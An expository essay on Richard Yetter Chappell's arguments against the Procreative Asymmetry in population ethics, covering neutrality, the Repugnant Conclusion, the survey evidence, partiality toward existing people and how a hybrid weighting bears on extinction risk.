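# Richard Yetter Chappell on the procreative asymmetry and the moral weight of future generations

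## The Asymmetry, the total view and the Repugnant Conclusion

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that studies choices about how many people will live, who they will be and how well their lives will go. Suppose a couple could have a child who would live a long and happy life, and nobody else would be better or worse off. Many people say that the child's happiness would not be a moral reason to have the child. Yet many of them would also say that if the child would live in unrelieved agony, that would be a very strong reason not to.

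Whether a life's happiness is a reason to create it may matter little to a single family deciding whether to have a child, because so much else bears on that choice, but it could matter a great deal for humanity as a whole. Barring catastrophe, most of the people who will ever live have not yet been born, and whether they are born depends partly on what people do now. If their happiness is a reason to create them, losing that future would be an enormous loss; otherwise, human extinction would be bad chiefly for those who died in it. The philosopher William MacAskill, who proposed the word "longtermism" in 2017, now defines it as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Someone can be a longtermist without thinking that happy lives are worth creating, for instance because they fear a future full of misery. But the argument that extinction would be bad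 because it would prevent a vast amount of happiness depends on that premise.

Richard Yetter Chappell, a moral philosopher who works from a broadly consequentialist perspective (consequentialists judge acts by how good or bad their outcomes are), has defended the premise for about a decade. The central text is *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, a short paper in which Chappell argues that common sense does not deny the premise. The *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* published the paper online in October 2016 and in print in 2017, in a special issue on ethics and future generations. Chappell also wrote *Parfit's Ethics* (2021), a short book on Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) founded population ethics as a field. With Darius Meissner and MacAskill, Chappell wrote *Population Ethics* (2023), a chapter of the free online textbook *An Introduction to Utilitarianism*. Chappell's blogs are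 *Philosophy, et cetera*, active from 2004 to 2022, and the newsletter *Good Thoughts*.

### The two halves of the Asymmetry

In *Problems of Population Theory* (1981), Jeff McMahan gave the name "the Asymmetry" to the pair of claims that there is a strong moral reason not to create a person whose life would be not worth living, but that the fact that a person's life would be worth living is not, taken alone, a moral reason to create them. Here, a life is worth living when the good in it outweighs the bad. The claim includes "taken alone" because a new child may delight its parents or one day support them, and nobody denies that such things can be reasons. The dispute is about whether the child's own happiness is a reason too.

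The claim about happy lives predates the name "the Asymmetry". In *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), Jan Narveson argued that utilitarians want to promote well-being but need not want more people. Narveson held that only an act's effects on people matter morally, and that the unborn are not people whom we affect by leaving them unborn. In 1973 Narveson summed up this view by saying that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

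The slogan covers only happiness, and extending it to misery gives an implausible result. Hardly anyone opposes making existing people miserable but is neutral about creating miserable people. McMahan raised this problem for Narveson's theory. If coming into existence can neither benefit nor harm a child, then a child born to a life of agony has not been harmed by being born. The theory therefore supports the claim that we have no moral reason to create happy lives, but undermines the claim that we have moral reason not to create miserable ones.

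Still, McMahan thought in 1981 that common sense approves of both claims, and he wrote again in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist* (2009) that most of us accept them. Chappell cites McMahan and a 2011 article by Melinda Roberts as evidence that philosophers widely attribute the Asymmetry to common sense. But McMahan could not find a justification for it and judged the prospects of a compelling one "not promising".

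If a child's life would contain 60 units of good and 40 of bad, and the good counted for nothing, the bad would be an unopposed reason against having the child. Every birth would then need a justification. Defenders of the Asymmetry do not want that result, so they must let the good cancel the bad. But they must also hold that the remaining 20 units give no reason to have the child, and that 20,000 would give none either. McMahan distinguishes a cancelling function of goods from a reason-giving function. Goods have both when the person already exists, but the Asymmetry assumes that they have only the first when the question is whether to create someone. McMahan called this assumption "strikingly ad hoc" and admitted to having no explanation for it.

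McMahan also tried to derive the Asymmetry from the idea that harming someone is worse than failing to benefit them. That idea supports at most the Weak Asymmetry, on which we still have some reason to create good lives, but more reason to prevent bad ones.

### The total view, neutrality and person-affecting views

The Asymmetry concerns reasons for action, but much of the debate around it concerns value, meaning which outcomes are better than others. On the total view, one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total well-being. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill write this total as N × Q, the number of people multiplied by their average welfare, where zero welfare marks a life that is neither worth living nor worth not living. On this view it makes no difference who has the well-being, so creating a new person at welfare 100 is slightly better than raising an existing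 person from 1 to 100, because it adds 100 units of well-being rather than 99.

Neutrality is the claim that adding a happy life makes the world neither better nor worse. It expresses the Asymmetry's claim about happy lives in terms of value. In *Should We Value Population?* (2005), John Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality and says he shares it, but argues that it must be given up. One of his arguments shows that "neutral" cannot mean "equally good". If it did, a world with an extra person at welfare 40 and an otherwise identical world with that person at 60 would each be exactly as good as the world without that person, and therefore as good as each other. But the world with the person at 60 is better, because it is better for that person and no worse for anyone else. A defender of neutrality therefore has to say that a world with the extra life and a world without it are incomparable,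 meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Broome allows that a different intuition might survive, on which people do no wrong by declining to have a child even when having one would improve the world.

Philosophers often arrive at neutrality about happy lives from the idea that well-being matters because it matters to somebody. On a person-affecting view, the value of an outcome depends on how it affects particular people. The narrow version holds that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing. Together, these principles imply neutrality. On the wide version, which Parfit formulated, a happy existence benefits the person who has it, even though never existing would not have been a misfortune. In practice, its verdicts resemble those of a view on which more well-being is simply better.

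The narrow version faces a problem about future generations even when extinction is not at issue. Chappell retells a case of Parfit's in which a community can either conserve or deplete its resources. Depletion gives people slightly better lives for two centuries, then much worse lives, though still worth living, for many centuries after. The choice changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so the people living in the depleted world would never have existed if the community had conserved. Depletion is therefore worse for none of them, and the narrow view implies that it is the better choice, which Chappell regards as absurd.

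### What each view makes of extinction

Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, sets out three positions on human extinction. Suppose everyone who exists either way has a welfare of 10, and if humanity survives there will also be many later people at 10. Antinatalists rank survival as worse. Pronatalists, including McMahan, rank extinction as worse, and McMahan considers it the worst of all practically possible outcomes. Roberts ranks neither above the other, but treats the later lives as neutral only if no available alternative would have been better for those same people. Roberts adds this restriction to address Broome's argument about adding the same person at two levels of welfare.

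Any likely extinction would kill billions of people, and their deaths are bad on all the views at issue. To set those deaths aside, Jonathan Glover imagined a pill that makes everyone alive better off but infertile. In Roberts's version, existing people have a welfare of 10 if all of them take it and 8 if many refuse, and refusal also leads to a great many later lives at 10. On the total view, refusal is better if the later people number more than a fifth of those now alive, because each later life adds 10 units and each existing person loses 2. On a narrow person-affecting view, taking the pill is better because it benefits everyone who exists anyway and is worse for nobody. Roberts's principles likewise imply that the last generation makes nothing worse by taking it.

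Extinction is therefore still harmful under neutrality. As Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill note, someone who holds a narrow view can still want to reduce the risk of extinction to protect people now alive. They may also care intensely about the far future if it might contain many miserable lives, since those count in full under the Asymmetry. Neutrality leaves out only the happy lives that extinction would prevent, which make up nearly all of what is at stake on the total view.

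### From ten billion excellent lives to the Repugnant Conclusion

The total view implies what Parfit called the "Repugnant Conclusion", that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. For example, ten billion people at welfare 100 have a total of 1,000 billion units, and two trillion people at welfare 1 have twice that. Most people find the conclusion very hard to believe, and Chappell feels this resistance too. Giving up the total view is not enough to avoid it, however, because Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox is another argument for the same conclusion.

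World A has 10 billion people at welfare 100. World A+ has the same people plus another 10 billion at welfare 20, living somewhere the first group never notices. The added people's lives are worth living and their existence harms no one, so A+ is surely no worse than A. In world B, the same 20 billion people as in A+ all have welfare 65. Compared with A+, the better-off group loses 35 each and the worse-off group gains 45 each. B has a higher total, a higher average and no inequality, so B is better than A+. If A+ is better than A, then B is better than A.

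The same two moves then apply to B. Each round doubles the population and cuts average welfare to 65 per cent of what it was, while total welfare rises by 30 per cent. After eleven rounds, life is barely worth living.

| World | People | Welfare per person | Total welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion | 100 | 1,000 billion | 100 |
| A+ | 10 billion + 10 billion | 100 and 20 | 1,200 billion | 60 |
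| B | 20 billion | 65 | 1,300 billion | 65 |
| B+ | 20 billion + 20 billion | 65 and 13 | 1,560 billion | 39 |
| C | 40 billion | 42.25 | 1,690 billion | 42.25 |
| Z (after 11 rounds) | 20,480 billion | about 0.9 | about 17,900 billion | about 0.9 |

Neutrality blocks the move from A to A+ if that move is supposed to make the world better, because on this view adding 10 billion happy lives does not improve the world. It does not block the move from A+ to B, because both worlds contain the same people.

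Neutrality offers only a partial escape from the Repugnant Conclusion, because it also implies that A+ is not worse than A. If A were better than B, it would also be better than A+, since B is better than A+. So B cannot be worse than A. The same reasoning applies to a world like Z if we add 9,990 billion people at welfare 1 to A, then bring all ten trillion people to 1.2. Defenders of neutrality can deny that this world is better than A, but they cannot say that it is worse. Broome finds this hard to reconcile with the intuition of neutrality. In the move from A to B, the original people lose 35 units each, which is bad, and the only other change is the addition of people, which is supposed to be neutral. Something bad plus something neutral should be bad overall. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can stop such losses from making the outcome worse.

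Michael Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008), which accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, makes the first move harder to resist by letting the original people gain from it. A million people at welfare 100 rise to 101, and 99 million newcomers arrive at welfare 1. Even someone who ignores the newcomers has a reason to prefer the larger world, since it is better for everyone who exists in both. Putting all 100 million people at welfare 3 then raises the total from 200 million to 300 million and removes the inequality. Someone who counts only the people common to the two worlds under comparison accepts both steps, yet must rank the first world above the last, because the original million have fallen from 100 to 3. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill list this circular ranking among the problems for person-affecting views. A defender of neutrality can avoid the circle by holding that the newcomers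 make the first two worlds incomparable. The second world is then not better than the first, even though each of the original million gains one unit, so Broome's greedy neutrality this time absorbs a benefit.

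## Is it good to create a happy life?

The first half of *Rethinking the Asymmetry* depends on a premise that Chappell calls Awesome Lives: it is good in itself that awesome lives come to exist. An awesome life is one that is very good by whatever standard one accepts. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters can picture a very pleasant life, and someone who thinks that love and creative achievement matter too can add those.

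Awesome Lives is a claim about value and the Asymmetry is a claim about reasons, so Chappell links them by assuming that we generally have some moral reason to make the world better. If an awesome life makes the world better, we have some reason to create it, and the Asymmetry is false. Awesome Lives is much weaker than the total view. It implies nothing about lives that are barely worth living, so a person can accept it and still reject the Repugnant Conclusion.

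Chappell supports Awesome Lives without trying to prove it. He appeals to the thought that the quality of the lives in a world is a large part of what makes that world good, and that a world full of flourishing people seems better than one without them. He grants that not everyone will agree, but the premise only has to be plausible enough that nobody who speaks for common sense can start by assuming it is false.

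### From "no duty" to "no good"

Chappell thinks people resist the premise mainly because they fear where it leads. They reason that if happy lives are good, we would seem to have a duty to create them, and since we plainly have no such duty, happy lives cannot be good. As an example, Chappell cites a 2014 essay by Christian Piller, who objects that valuing extra lives conflicts with a deeply held conviction that "destruction is forbidden; creation is not obligatory".

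This reasoning relies on a general principle that if we are not required to do something, there is nothing good about doing it. The principle has absurd results elsewhere. Most people think they have no duty to give all they can to the global poor, but they do not conclude that the welfare of the poor is worthless. Chappell has since named this mistake the "No Duty → No Good" fallacy, and points out that nobody denies that saving dialysis patients is good on the grounds that we would then all have to donate a kidney. Chappell thinks the mistake is especially odd in philosophers who reject consequentialism, since they already believe that people may do less than the best, and they call acts that are good but go beyond duty "supererogatory".

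If happy lives are good, something else must explain why nobody has to create them, and Chappell points to the burden of doing so. Pregnancy alone is arguably more demanding than donating a kidney, and afterward the child must be raised or given up for adoption. Chappell argues that a requirement can also demand too much by intruding on a deeply personal decision, even for people who want children and may find the burden small. For example, a duty to have sex would be intolerable even for people who enjoy sex.

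The duty not to create a miserable child is different because no decent person wants to have one, so the duty is almost no burden. Chappell uses this to explain why it is wrong to knowingly create a miserable life but permissible not to create an awesome one. He accepts this difference in what is permissible but attributes it to how human reproduction happens to work, so it should disappear if creating people were easy.

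As an example of the fallacy, Chappell had quoted a political theorist's remark that longtermism moralises procreative choice in a way that conflicts with feminist commitments. The theorist replied in an online exchange that the remark was not about a duty to have children. On the theorist's account, to moralise a decision is to judge it morally where such judgement is out of place. If a child's happiness is always a reason to have the child, that reason applies whatever the prospective parents' plans and circumstances. Moralised views of procreation have also helped to subordinate women, and longtermists, who are trying to set priorities for society as a whole, will want people to believe that having children is good.

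Chappell agreed that people should believe it is good to create a happy life, but denied that anything troubling follows. Donating a kidney is also good, he argued, and should remain entirely up to the donor. He and the theorist were partly answering different questions. The theorist took no position on whether neutrality is true, so the objection cannot show that happy lives lack value. It concerns what might happen if an influential movement spread the belief that happy lives have value. The kidney comparison does not settle that concern, because kidney donation has no comparable history of social pressure on women.

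### A Distant Realm

To show that neutrality is false, and not just that one argument for it is bad, Chappell needs a case in which creating happy people burdens nobody. He invents one called A Distant Realm. A colony of happy, flourishing people will come into existence in a faraway place that nobody can reach, unless you pick and eat a particular apple.

Nobody has to be pregnant, raise a child or ever meet the colonists, and you give up only an apple. Chappell thinks you clearly have good reason not to eat the apple, and that eating it would probably be wrong. The first judgement refutes the Asymmetry, because the reason comes from the happiness of people who might never exist. The second would show that the difference in what is permissible is not a basic moral principle either.

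Many people think that duties to refrain from something are stricter than duties to do something. Avoiding a miserable child is a matter of refraining, whereas having a happy child is a matter of acting, so a direct comparison would mix the difference between refraining and acting with the difference between misery and happiness. Chappell removes the first difference by having the colony appear by default, which makes the happy case a matter of refraining too. The colony's distance also matters because it means there are no would-be parents. A believer in the Asymmetry can say that sterilising people against their will is wrong because it violates the would-be parents' autonomy, but cannot say this about preventing the colony.

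The default may still influence the intuition. If the colonists are already on their way, eating the apple can feel like taking something from them. A reversed version, in which the colony appears only if you eat a slightly sour apple, would test this. Chappell's explanation predicts that you would have good reason to eat it, since the sacrifice is still trivial. Anyone who sees a reason only in the original case is probably responding to the interference.

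Chappell's argument doesn't require happiness and misery to count equally. He grants the Weak Asymmetry, and allows that a burden heavy enough to excuse someone from creating an awesome life might not excuse creating a miserable one. Even if a unit of misery counted three times as much as a unit of happiness, happiness would still give some reason to create a life, which is all the argument needs. Partiality towards existing people, which Chappell discusses in the second half of the paper, could also lower the weight of possible people's happiness without reducing it to zero.

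### Suffering and benefits to others

The most direct rebuttal is the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Chappell's "Rethinking the Asymmetry"*, which defends minimalist views, on which outcomes improve only when they contain less of what is bad. Its first argument is that Awesome Lives owes its appeal to the good that happy people do for others. We are used to flourishing people comforting friends and helping strangers, and we may fail to set this aside when told to. The Center suggests imagining lives that affect nobody else, such as lives spent alone in a simulation, and expects many people to find it less obviously good to create them.

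A Distant Realm already cuts the colonists off from everyone but one another. On a minimalist view, the help they give one another cannot be a reason to create the colony, since without the colony there would be no troubles to relieve. The Center therefore has to say that the intuition about the apple is a mistaken habit carried over from ordinary life. That may be right, but the intuition that happy lives are neutral could be the same kind of mistake, since people also form it by thinking about ordinary families.

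The Center also asks whether the colonists suffer. Even the best real lives include heartbreak, failure and eventually death. If the colonists experience none of this, the case has little bearing on real decisions about having children. If they do, one could argue that there is strong reason to eat the apple, because that would prevent all their suffering and the colony's absence would trouble nobody.

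The first alternative is enough for Chappell's purpose, since a reason to create even perfect lives would refute the Asymmetry. The second depends on denying that the good in a life can make up for the bad, which makes almost every birth regrettable. Most defenders of the Asymmetry want to avoid that result, but Knutsson (2024) welcomes it, holding that the best possible population size is zero. Knutsson borrows an image from the philosopher Christoph Fehige to explain how one small frustration could make an otherwise perfect life worse than nothing. A perfect life is like a barrel filled to the brim. It is as good as it could be, which on this view means neutral, and removing a single glass of water leaves it less than full.

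The Center's last argument applies even if Awesome Lives is true. Resources spent on creating happy people could instead prevent extreme suffering, and one may hold that no number of happy lives outweighs such suffering. The Center calls this a practical Asymmetry and says that Chappell offers no argument against it. The Center is right about the apple case, because leaving the apple alone takes nothing away from people in agony. A Distant Realm shows at most that happy lives count when nothing else is at stake.

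### Frick's conditional reasons

Johann Frick defends the Asymmetry without denying that happiness is good for the people who have it. He draws a comparison with promises. If you make a promise, you have a reason to keep it, but you have no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them. Frick holds that our reasons to give people well-being are likewise conditional on their existence. On this view, you fail a person if you create them to live in misery, but you don't fail anyone by not creating a happy child, because the demand for the child's happiness arises only if the child exists.

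The account also addresses McMahan's objection that it is ad hoc to say the good in a life can cancel the bad but gives no reason to create that life. Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, explains Frick's answer in terms of a dampener, a consideration that weakens the reasons against an act without being a reason for it. The joys of an ordinary life could then justify creating it despite its pains, without giving anyone a reason to create it.

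Chappell answers that this makes the existence of people no better than nothing. Keeping a promise is no better than never having made it, so if happy lives are like kept promises, a flourishing world is no better than an empty one. Frick can avoid part of this conclusion by valuing humanity's survival on other grounds, as he has argued elsewhere that we should. But on his account, the colonists' happiness would still be no reason to spare the apple. People who feel that it is a reason should doubt the comparison with promises, but Frick's account offers a worked-out alternative to those who don't.

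In *After the Spike* (2025), a book about the prospect of a shrinking world population, the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso describe a world in which half the people you know and love had never existed. You would not miss them, because you would not know about them. Yet when you compare that world with the actual one, you are surely glad that they are here. Chappell praised the book warmly in a 2025 review and extended the thought to strangers, arguing that their existence matters just as their suffering does.

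The case is vivid because it concerns people the reader already loves, but this also weakens it. One commenter on the review objected that, by the same reasoning, we should be sad not to have twice as many friends, and most of us are not. Gladness that a friend exists may come from attachment, which we cannot feel towards someone who never lived, or from what the friend has done for us. A Distant Realm is less moving but better controlled, because it leaves out both attachment and personal benefit.

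### What ordinary people think

Chappell claims that mature common sense rejects the Asymmetry. Spears (2019) tested something close to this in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, surveying Americans online about a couple who have two children and are undecided about a third. Respondents marked each possible fact about the decision as an ethical reason for having the child, a reason against, or irrelevant. One was that the child would have an especially happy life, and another was that the child would have an especially unhappy one.

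Of 232 respondents, 74.1 per cent treated both facts as relevant. Just 12.5 per cent gave the answer that fits the Asymmetry, that only the unhappy life mattered. A second version, with a nine-point scale and 186 new respondents, produced almost the same split. Spears then ran a study in which each person considered a child whose life would have a single quality level from 0 to 10. The better the life, the more often people counted it in favour of having the child.

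Aaron objects that respondents may have counted the joy a happy child would bring its parents and siblings. Or they may have thought that the couple were worried about serious illness, and that learning the child will be very happy would remove that worry. Respondents who thought this had no better box to tick than "reason in favour", and neither did those who think of happiness as a dampener. By Aaron's reading of the graphs, when lives were graded from 0 to 10, no more than about 47 per cent counted even the best possible life as a reason in favour.

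Spears had used a further study of 264 people to try to rule out effects on others. Half read that the parents, their other children and everyone else would be equally well off whether or not the couple had the baby, which made no detectable difference. This check is useful, but it had only 12 people for each combination of life quality and wording, and it does not address reassurance or dampening. Wording may also partly explain the low figure of 47 per cent. In the study that introduced the scale from 0 to 10, the "irrelevant" option added that the fact might still matter to the couple for non-moral reasons, so people who cared about the child's happiness could express that concern by choosing it.

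Spears (2022) answers in *Reply to Aaron* that an intuition should come before theory. If isolating the Asymmetry takes so much philosophical care, ordinary people may not have that intuition. This helps Chappell against philosophers who cite common sense for the Asymmetry. It helps the case for Awesome Lives less, since support for that also depended on the wording.

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues asked about value more directly in *Population ethical intuitions* (2022). They described a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) through 0 (neutral) to +100 (the greatest bliss). In one study, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million neutral people and rated how much better or worse one more person would make it. In another, 369 Americans began with either an empty world or one of ten billion neutral people. Ratings ran from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better).

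| World before the addition | Person at +100 added | Person at −100 added | Person at 0 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million neutral people | 5.06 | 3.08 | 4.23 |
| Nobody | 5.64 | 2.38 | 4.25 |
| Ten billion neutral people | 4.74 | 3.14 | 4.04 |

Neutrality predicts a rating of 4 for the happy person, but the average was higher in all three worlds. Happiness raised the ratings about as much as misery lowered them, so these averages do not show even the Weak Asymmetry. They also do not show how many people accept neutrality, because high ratings from some people can raise the average above 4 even if a group of others answered 4.

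Caviola and colleagues did not tell respondents to ignore effects on other people, so some may have assumed that the happy newcomer would help others. The empty world partly addresses this concern, since it contains nobody for the newcomer to help, and the happy person received the highest rating of all there. But people may dislike a world with no one in it, and they rated even a neutral newcomer slightly above 4 there. The newcomer at +100 also raised average happiness in the populated worlds, so a respondent who cared only about the average would have called the addition an improvement.

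A later experiment in the same paper separates the two. Caviola and colleagues compared a world of 1,000 people at +100 with a world containing the same 1,000 people and another 1,000 at +10, living too far away for the groups to meet. This resembles the step from A to A+ in the Mere Addition Paradox. Respondents told to rely on intuition preferred the smaller world, with an average rating of 2.71 on a scale where 4 meant the two worlds were equally good. Those told to reflect were closer to indifference, at 3.39. When asked in general terms, respondents said that it is good for happy people to come into existence even if they are less happy than the current average.

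Respondents' preference for larger happy populations faded as the numbers grew. On average they preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion, even though the instructions ruled out overcrowding and shortages. Some comments showed that people worried about overcrowding anyway. The belief that adding one happy person is good is therefore not enough to support an argument that multiplies the value of one happy life by the vast number of people who might live in the future.

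The ratings also don't show what people think anyone should do. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may regard creating a happy person as good but not required, the combination Chappell attributes to common sense. In preliminary studies, they found that people required more happiness to make up for suffering when asked about creating a population than when asked about its value. One pilot asked 172 people about a button that would create ten people who generally suffer and some number who are generally happy. The median respondent would press it only if it created at least 1,000 happy people.

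## How much more should existing people count?

Someone who would leave the apple alone in A Distant Realm may still think that people who already exist should take priority. In the 2011 article that Chappell cites, Roberts suggested that nearly everyone shares this conviction, and illustrated it with Ann, who exists, and Ben, who need never exist. In the second half of *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, Chappell examines whether the conviction supports the Asymmetry.

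In Chappell's example, Ann's quality of life is close to zero. You can raise it by some amount for several decades, or you can create Ben, who would enjoy that same amount of welfare for about as long. The total view ranks the options equally, but Chappell thinks you clearly ought to help Ann.

### Variabilism

Roberts explains the case with a principle called Variabilism. A person suffers a loss in an outcome if another available outcome would have been better for them, and Roberts allows that existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing. On Variabilism, a loss counts in full if the person ever exists in the outcome where they suffer it, and not at all if they don't.

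If you create Ben, Ann misses decades of good life, and her loss counts because she exists. If you help Ann, Ben misses a whole life, but his loss doesn't count because he never exists. The same reasoning implies both halves of the Asymmetry. A miserable child suffers its loss in the outcome where it exists, so the loss counts against creating it. A happy child suffers a loss only if its parents don't create it, and then the loss doesn't count.

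Chappell finds this ad hoc, since it gives no reason why the benefits of existing should not count. Roberts had answered that charge in a comment on Chappell's blog post *Non-identity, Variability and Actualist Partiality* (2013), arguing that a flesh-and-blood creature suffers one of these losses, while nobody who ever lives suffers the other. The difference does seem relevant, but it is at least as good a reason to give the second loss less weight as to give it none.

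McMahan imagines that we could populate a distant planet with a great many people who would have good lives and a much smaller number who would have bad ones. Roberts agrees that this is permissible, because each possible person faces a gamble with good odds, like a child whose parents choose a promising but risky treatment. But Roberts also accepts that the populated planet is a worse outcome than the empty one, however large the happy majority. If the happiness of possible people were merely discounted, rather than given no weight, a large enough majority would make the populated planet better.

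### Partiality towards antecedently existing people

Chappell looks for an explanation of the Ann and Ben case that still gives happy lives some value. Counting average welfare as well as the total does not adequately explain the case, because either choice would barely change the average in a very large population, while helping Ann does not become less important as the population grows.

Chappell prefers the prioritarian idea that benefits matter more when they go to people who are badly off. Ann is badly off, but Ben isn't if you don't create him, because he then has no level of welfare. To test this explanation, Chappell replaces Ann with Annabelle, who is already very well off but could be made even better off. He finds it less clear that you should help Annabelle than that you should help Ann, which suggests that Ann's low welfare explains much of the intuition that you should help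 her.

Some people will still favour Annabelle. Chappell suspects that they accept a principle of partiality towards antecedently existing people, meaning those who do or will exist whatever we now choose. Under this principle, people whose existence depends on our choice count for less. It is milder than what the philosopher Peter Singer calls the prior existence view, which gives those people no weight.

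Chappell also claims that partiality fits our attachments better than Variabilism does. If Bob had existed all along in Ann's place, with an equally good life, that world would be equivalent to ours under Variabilism, because each person's loss falls in the world where that person never exists and so doesn't count. But if Ann were your child, you would probably find the other world lamentable because she isn't in it. The example is persuasive about parents, but it is weaker evidence that everyone should be partial to existing strangers.

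### Miserable Moe and predictable regret

When a miserable life is at stake, simple partiality can favor a choice that you can foresee having reason to regret. Suppose you can either prevent Moe from coming into existence with a welfare of −10 or spare Ann, who already exists, a harm of 6. If possible people count half, Moe's interest in not existing counts for 5, so you spare Ann. But once Moe exists, his misery counts in full, 10 against Ann's 6, and you have reason to regret your choice.

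Chappell thinks that result is tolerable. People may reasonably favour a friend over a stranger, then later befriend the stranger and regret having slighted them. Priority for the badly off would also protect Moe in most versions of the case, because Ann would usually still be far better off than him after the harm. If the harm would make Ann just as miserable as Moe, Chappell is less sure that sparing her would be wrong.

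For readers who are sure, he offers a rule against choices that we can predict we will have reason to regret. For example, it seems wrong to benefit your child if doing so does more harm to a second child whom you know you will have later. The rule forbids discounting Moe's interest in not existing, because acting on the discount brings Moe into existence and so removes the reason for discounting him. It allows discounting Ben's interest in existing, because if you help Ann, Ben never exists and there is nobody for whose sake you should regret the discount. Possible misery therefore counts in full and possible happiness only in part, which gives the Weak Asymmetry.

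McMahan (2024) has come to hold a similar view. In *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, he accepts that there is a reason to create well-off people, but thinks it is weaker than the reason to give an existing person an equal benefit. He applies little or no discount to the reason against creating miserable people. He concedes that this may imply a "Sadistic Conclusion", on which creating enough people whose lives are worth living would be worse than creating one person whose life is not worth living.

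Whether Chappell's view has the same problem depends on what he discounts. Suppose a life contains 60 units of good and 40 of bad. If only the goods are discounted by half, the life scores 30 − 40 = −10, and enough such lives would be worse than one life of misery. But Chappell discounts a person's interest in existing, which most naturally means the balance of the whole life. Halving that balance reduces it from 20 to 10, which is still a reason to create the life.

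Chappell also uses regret to handle a case in which Variabilism seems to do better. You can create nobody, create Ann at welfare 1 and Ben at 9, or create Ann alone at 10. Some people think it would be wrong to create both, because that is so much worse for Ann. Variabilism supports this verdict, since Ann's loss of 9 counts if she exists, while Ben's loss doesn't count if he is never created. Partiality produces a tie between creating both and creating Ann alone. Because you could create nobody, both people's existence depends on your choice, so both get the same reduced weight and the totals are equal. Chappell breaks the tie by adding that, other things equal, we should avoid options we would have reason to regret. If you create both, you have reason to wish, for Ann's sake, that you had created her alone, but if you create Ann alone, nobody exists for whose sake you should wish otherwise.

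### The hybrid view

In *Saving Lives vs Creating Lives*, Chappell (2022) develops partiality into an alternative to the total view. The total view treats saving a life and creating one as equivalent, all else equal, and Chappell considers this perhaps the strongest objection to it. Funding fertility treatment, for example, is no adequate substitute for funding bednets that protect children from malaria.

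A defender of the total view might reply that death is bad in itself because it thwarts people's plans. Chappell agrees but doubts that this can explain enough. He imagines a society that grows fetuses in artificial wombs, where some die painlessly just after becoming sentient. If death were terrible in itself, the society might have to prioritize preventing these brief lives over saving people or reducing suffering, which Chappell finds hard to believe.

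He therefore distinguishes person-directed reasons, which are reasons to help a particular person for that person's sake, from impersonal reasons, which are reasons to make the world better that we don't owe to anyone in particular. We have reasons of both kinds to save a child, but only an impersonal reason to create one. This hybrid view gives possible people some weight but gives existing people extra weight.

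In the comments, a reader proposed measuring the difference with a number, C, in effect the weight of a created life relative to a saved one. C is 1 on the total view and 0 on a narrow person-affecting view. Chappell replied that he would be most comfortable with around 0.5, but could easily be persuaded of anything from roughly 0.2 to 0.8.

If C is 0.5, creating two lives matters as much as saving one. If C is 0.2, it takes five new lives to match one saved, and if C is 0.8, it takes 1.25. So the hybrid view can favour a fertility programme over bednets. If the programme could create three equally good lives for the price of saving one, it would be the better use of money at 0.5, but not at 0.2.

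### A one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk

Chappell argues that many weak impersonal reasons can add up to an overwhelming reason to prevent human extinction. Suppose 8 billion people are alive, 10 trillion more will live if humanity survives, and a project cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million. In expectation, the project saves 8,000 present lives and makes possible 10 million future ones. Each future person counts at weight C because they will exist only if humanity survives.

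| C | Present lives | Future lives, weighted by C | Future lives as a multiple of present lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 10 million | 1,250 |
| 0.5 | 8,000 | 5 million | 625 |
| 0.2 | 8,000 | 2 million | 250 |
| 0 | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |

Future lives outweigh present ones once C exceeds 8,000 divided by 10 million, or 0.0008. The size of the risk reduction cancels out, so the threshold depends only on the ratio of future to present people. With 80 billion future people instead of 10 trillion, the threshold would be 0.1, still below Chappell's range.

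A donor would also want to compare the project with other uses of the money. If the same sum would certainly save 100,000 people now, the project would be better only if C were above 0.0092. That is more than ten times the earlier threshold, but still far below 0.2.

The calculation assumes that value adds up linearly. On this assumption, the ten-trillionth happy life adds as much value as the first, which variable value views deny, and a one-in-a-million chance of a million lives is worth as much as one life for certain. The calculation also assumes that each saved life has as much welfare at stake as each created one. This favours existing people, because most of them have already lived part of their lives.

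All the future lives in the example are good. If some are miserable, and we follow the rule against predictable regret, C matters much more, because misery counts in full while happiness is weighted by C. Suppose each miserable life is as bad as each happy life is good. If C is 0.5, the future lives have positive value overall only if fewer than a third are miserable. If C is 0.2, the limit is a sixth. On the total view, it is a half.

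### Where the weight comes from

Chappell does not derive C, and calls its size a really hard question. Wilkinson (2024), in *The Two-Tier Problem*, reports that no philosopher who gives extra weight to benefits for particular people has been able to say how much. Parfit once assumed a factor of two for the sake of argument, but gave no rationale for it and later abandoned the view.

Roberts supposes that twenty created lives balance one existing person's loss, and asks whether having twenty more children would make up for causing or allowing a two-year-old's welfare to fall from 10 to zero. Roberts thinks it would not, and doubts that any number would. The objection is weaker where we cause the harm, because saving twenty other children would not excuse that either. But where we merely fail to help, a defender of the hybrid view has to accept that some number of new lives would be enough,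 and at 0.5 the number is small.

Intuitions about particular cases also suggest very different weights. McMahan (2013), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People’s Lives*, discusses Parfit's example of two medical programmes. One treats 1,000 fetuses who would otherwise be born with a disability. The other tests couples before conception, so that 1,000 different children are born without a disability. Many people think it makes no difference which programme is cancelled, and that if the first could help only 999, it should be cancelled. This suggests that C is very close to 1. If C were 0.5, treating 501 fetuses would be better than running the entire second programme.

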